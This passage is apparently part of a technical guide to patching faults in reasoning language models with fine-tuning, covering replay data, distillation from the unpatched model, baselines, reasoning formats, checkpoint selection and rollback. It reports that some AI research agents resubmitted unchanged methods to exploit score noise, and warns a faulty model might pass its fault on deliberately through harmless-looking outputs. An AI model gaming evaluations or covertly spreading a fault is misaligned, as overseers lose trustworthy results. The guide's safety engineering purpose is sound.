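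Ranking answers by confidence also works poorly when the model is confidently wrong. This happened on one set of arithmetic problems, where accuracy ended at 59.6%, compared with 67.7% when the answers were ranked by the task's metric. A model may be just as confident when it shows the fault a developer wants to remove, so confidence is a poor filter for replay in a safety patch.

These tasks were short, and none tested long reasoning. For a first patch, the method differs little from what de la Fuente and Conmy did, because the latest version is the unpatched model. For the second, the replay would come from a model that no longer has the first fault. This should make the replay safer, but the eight-task experiment didn't involve removing faults.

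### Using the old model to repair the new one

A developer whose patch has damaged a model can use the version from before the patch as a teacher, as Thinking Machines did after training Qwen3-8B on company documents. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
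| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

The chat data were Qwen3-8B's own answers, so the third row is a form of mixed replay. Mixtures with at least 30% chat data preserved most of the IFEval score, but no mixture preserved all of it. Qwen3-8B's own answers worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, which again suggests that which model wrote the answers matters more than how capable that model is. LoRA didn't solve the problem either, because the model learned less about the documents and still followed instructions less well.

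Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, compared this kind of repair with simpler ones. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on science questions and then on tool use, and the second stage lowered its science accuracy from 60.8% to 56.0%. They then tried to restore that accuracy, using three random seeds.

| Repair | Science | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
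| None | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| Distillation from the earlier version | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Replay of stored data | 66.2 | 66.3 |

Distillation restored no more science than ordinary SFT and less than replay. It beat SFT only on tool use, by one point, and SFT matched or slightly beat it on six general tests. The difference was much larger in one of two longer runs with four tasks. In that run, retraining on the first task with SFT cut tool use from 70.1% to 56.7% and code from 58.7% to zero, while distillation kept both within a point of their earlier scores. Every repair in the table raised the science score above the original 60.8%, so the model was learning some new science as well as recovering what it had lost.

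Using the old model to repair a safety patch is risky because the old model still has the fault. Thinking Machines avoided this problem because its old model only lacked the new knowledge, and the repair used chat prompts that didn't require that knowledge. A smaller experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues shows the risk. Their teacher was good at science but solved only 20% of the tool-use problems. It improved the student's science but lowered its tool-use score from 65.0% to 57.7%.

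A teacher that misbehaves could undo a patch in the same way. Instructing the old model to behave safely while it teaches might help, as it did when Fu and colleagues trained models to refuse. Neither distillation experiment here tested a safety patch, so there is better evidence for mixing in replay during the patch than for distilling afterwards.

### First, record a baseline

Developers should start by measuring the unpatched model on hard problems that need long reasoning. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, damaged student models mostly kept their IFEval and MMLU scores but failed at competition mathematics.

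Even careful safety work can leave capability losses undetected. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for patches for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. They checked capability only on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, and acknowledge that the patches may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. They rejected a patch only if the patched model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. On a 198-question test, a patch that lowered the score from 70% to 57% would pass that check.

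The baseline needs a token limit high enough for the original model to finish. De la Fuente and Conmy allowed 20,000 tokens per question because smaller limits cut off the original model's normal reasoning. They also required a clear final answer, since a looser scorer gave credit to responses that never reached one.

The tests should cover several skills, with a separate score for each, because an average could hide a collapse in one of them. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning caused a collapse on at least one benchmark in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. One model trained by Liu, Chen and colleagues fell from 67.3% to 9.3% on code after learning tool use, because it stopped writing code in the right format. Its score rose back to 61.3% after training on mathematics.

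Including hard questions on the patch's subject would also be sensible. Replay on everyday requests might protect reasoning on those requests but leave it damaged on prompts like the patch examples. De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test this, so this part of the advice is inference.

### Choose who writes the patch data

Training on the student's own text usually does less harm, but a stronger teacher's text often changes the behaviour more. Teacher-written data with the student's replay mixed in is a reasonable first choice, because it gave the best combination of low harm and behaviour change in the Qwen3-32B experiment. The alternative is to have the student rewrite the teacher's examples, as Xie and colleagues did with refusals.

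Simply asking for a rewrite doesn't guarantee text that the student would write by itself. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate rewriter with reinforcement learning. A rewrite received no reward unless its answer and reasoning were correct. Correct rewrites received more reward if the original model assigned them high probability given only the question, and if they differed from other rewrites of the same example.

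Mistral-7B lost 7.4% of its average score on general tests after training on mathematics with these rewrites, compared with 19.2% after training on the unmodified data. Its gains in mathematics were about the same in both cases. In a smaller Llama model, removing the reward for probable text lowered the general score from 43.1% to 39.4%. None of these models was a reasoning model, and nobody has compared rewriting with mixed replay on the same safety patch.

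Training on the student's own text is also risky, because the student still has the fault. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* warns that a faulty model's outputs might pass the fault back even when they look harmless, and that a capable model might do this deliberately. Developers can generate the replay data from prompts unrelated to the fault, use as little of it as works, and read a sample. These precautions are inferences, and none would reliably catch a fault that leaves no visible sign in the text.

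Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents used the target model's own outputs in most of their patches (74% of 1,601 attempts). This shows that such data can correct a range of faults, but not that it works better than a teacher's, because the rules banned stronger teachers.

### Set the reasoning format for each example

A patch dataset often mixes examples that have reasoning traces with examples that don't. In the Qwen3-32B experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy turned reasoning on in the template for examples with traces and off for those without. They warn that using one setting for the whole dataset can train the model to write an empty trace, which lowers GPQA accuracy and weakens the patch.

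When the format was set correctly, adding ordinary instruction data hardly changed the result. The model scored 51.0% on GPQA with these data and 48.0% without them, and its rate of harmful responses stayed below 3%. Correct formatting therefore prevents one kind of damage but doesn't replace replay.

Before training, a developer should print one fully formatted example of each kind, with all its tags, and mark which tokens count towards the loss. This check takes minutes and would reveal any empty reasoning trace the template had added. It is practical advice rather than an experimental result.

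### Mix in the replay

The replay data should be the unpatched model's own answers to general requests, with full reasoning traces, shuffled among the patch examples from the first step. The Qwen3-32B experiment supports each of these choices.

How much replay data to use is less clear. Replay made up 23% of the data there and at least 30% in the better mixtures for the company assistant, while a replay budget of 1% helped on the eight short tasks. Nobody has varied the share while measuring both hard reasoning and a safety patch. These results suggest starting at about a quarter and also trying a smaller and a larger share, though this is an inference.

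A lower learning rate is worth trying at the same time, although Lin and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested removed the trade-off completely.

### Compare checkpoints on the same tests

Developers should save several checkpoints and compare each one with the baseline on behaviour, accuracy, valid traces and finished answers. Traces need their own check because, as Twist and colleagues showed, a model can stop producing valid ones even when its accuracy on the task does not fall. When comparing finished answers, developers should use the same questions for both models, because a damaged model tends to leave the hard ones unanswered.

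Harmful behaviour should be measured by type as well as on average, because one type can increase while the average falls. In one evaluation of the released Qwen3-32B versions, midtraining lowered the average harmful rate from 12.3% to 4.3%. Data leaks fell from 20.0% to zero, but the rate of letting someone die rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

A patch for one fault can worsen another. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 patch an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any patch that significantly worsened one of the ten faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it suspect more often that it was being tested. With the best patch, which used about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on their alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

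Scores can also change when the model hasn't. De la Fuente and Conmy found that one grader flagged about twice as many cases of letting someone die as the grader they finally used. In another comparison, an 8.3-point gap between two models shrank to 0.2 points when they tested both in the same session. They recommend testing the versions together, or at least retesting the original model in every batch.

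Choosing the best of many checkpoints adds a further bias, because the top score is partly due to luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this about their own best patches, each the top result of about 150. Some of their agents exploited this bias by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score. A developer should choose the checkpoint on one set of tests and report its results on another.

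The pattern of results can suggest what to change next. The pairings below are inferences from the experiments, and no one has tested them as a set of rules.

| After the patch | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Traces are empty or missing | Examples without traces in the wrong format | Correct the format, or mask the empty trace |
| Traces begin but many answers never arrive | Reasoning copied from another model | Add more of the student's own replay |
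| Answers arrive but more of them are wrong | The patch has moved the model too far | Lower the learning rate or rewrite the data |
| Reasoning is intact but the fault remains | The patch is too weak, or replay too strong | Use less replay or a stronger teacher |
| The model refuses harmless requests | Too few examples of when to help | Add harmless requests with full answers |

### Test whether the patch lasts

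Before release, the developer should train a copy of the patched model the way it will probably be trained next, and repeat the behaviour tests during that training. Behaviour may be worst partway through, so a single test at the end could miss the problem. The Qwen3-32B patch that washed out is good evidence for this step, although the result comes from one seed.

A reasoning model may well be trained next with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Neither de la Fuente and Conmy nor Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether their patches last through such training. If a patch fades, midtraining on documents about the desired behaviour may help it last. Including the patch examples in the later training may also help, but this is an inference from how replay works.

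### Keep the version from before the patch

Keeping the old weights lets a developer withdraw a bad patch. The developer can also use the old model to generate more replay data, to act as a teacher in distillation, and to check whether a surprising score comes from the patch or from the test. The advice to keep the old weights comes from ordinary engineering practice, not from experiments.

Some newer repair methods also need saved weights. *Spectral Unforgetting* compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, then tries to keep the part of the change that carries the new task and reverse the rest. Moving all the weights back towards the old model restores lost abilities but also removes what the model learned from the patch. *HyperRepair* (2026) instead freezes the fine-tuned weights and adds a separate repair path. Switching that path off restores the fine-tuned model's exact predictions,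 so a failed repair is easy to undo.

Rolling back a safety patch restores the original fault. A developer should therefore also keep the last patched version that passed every test, and decide before release which failures would justify returning to each version. A drop in mathematics scores might justify returning to the previous patched version, but would rarely justify restoring a model that leaks data in four out of ten simulations.
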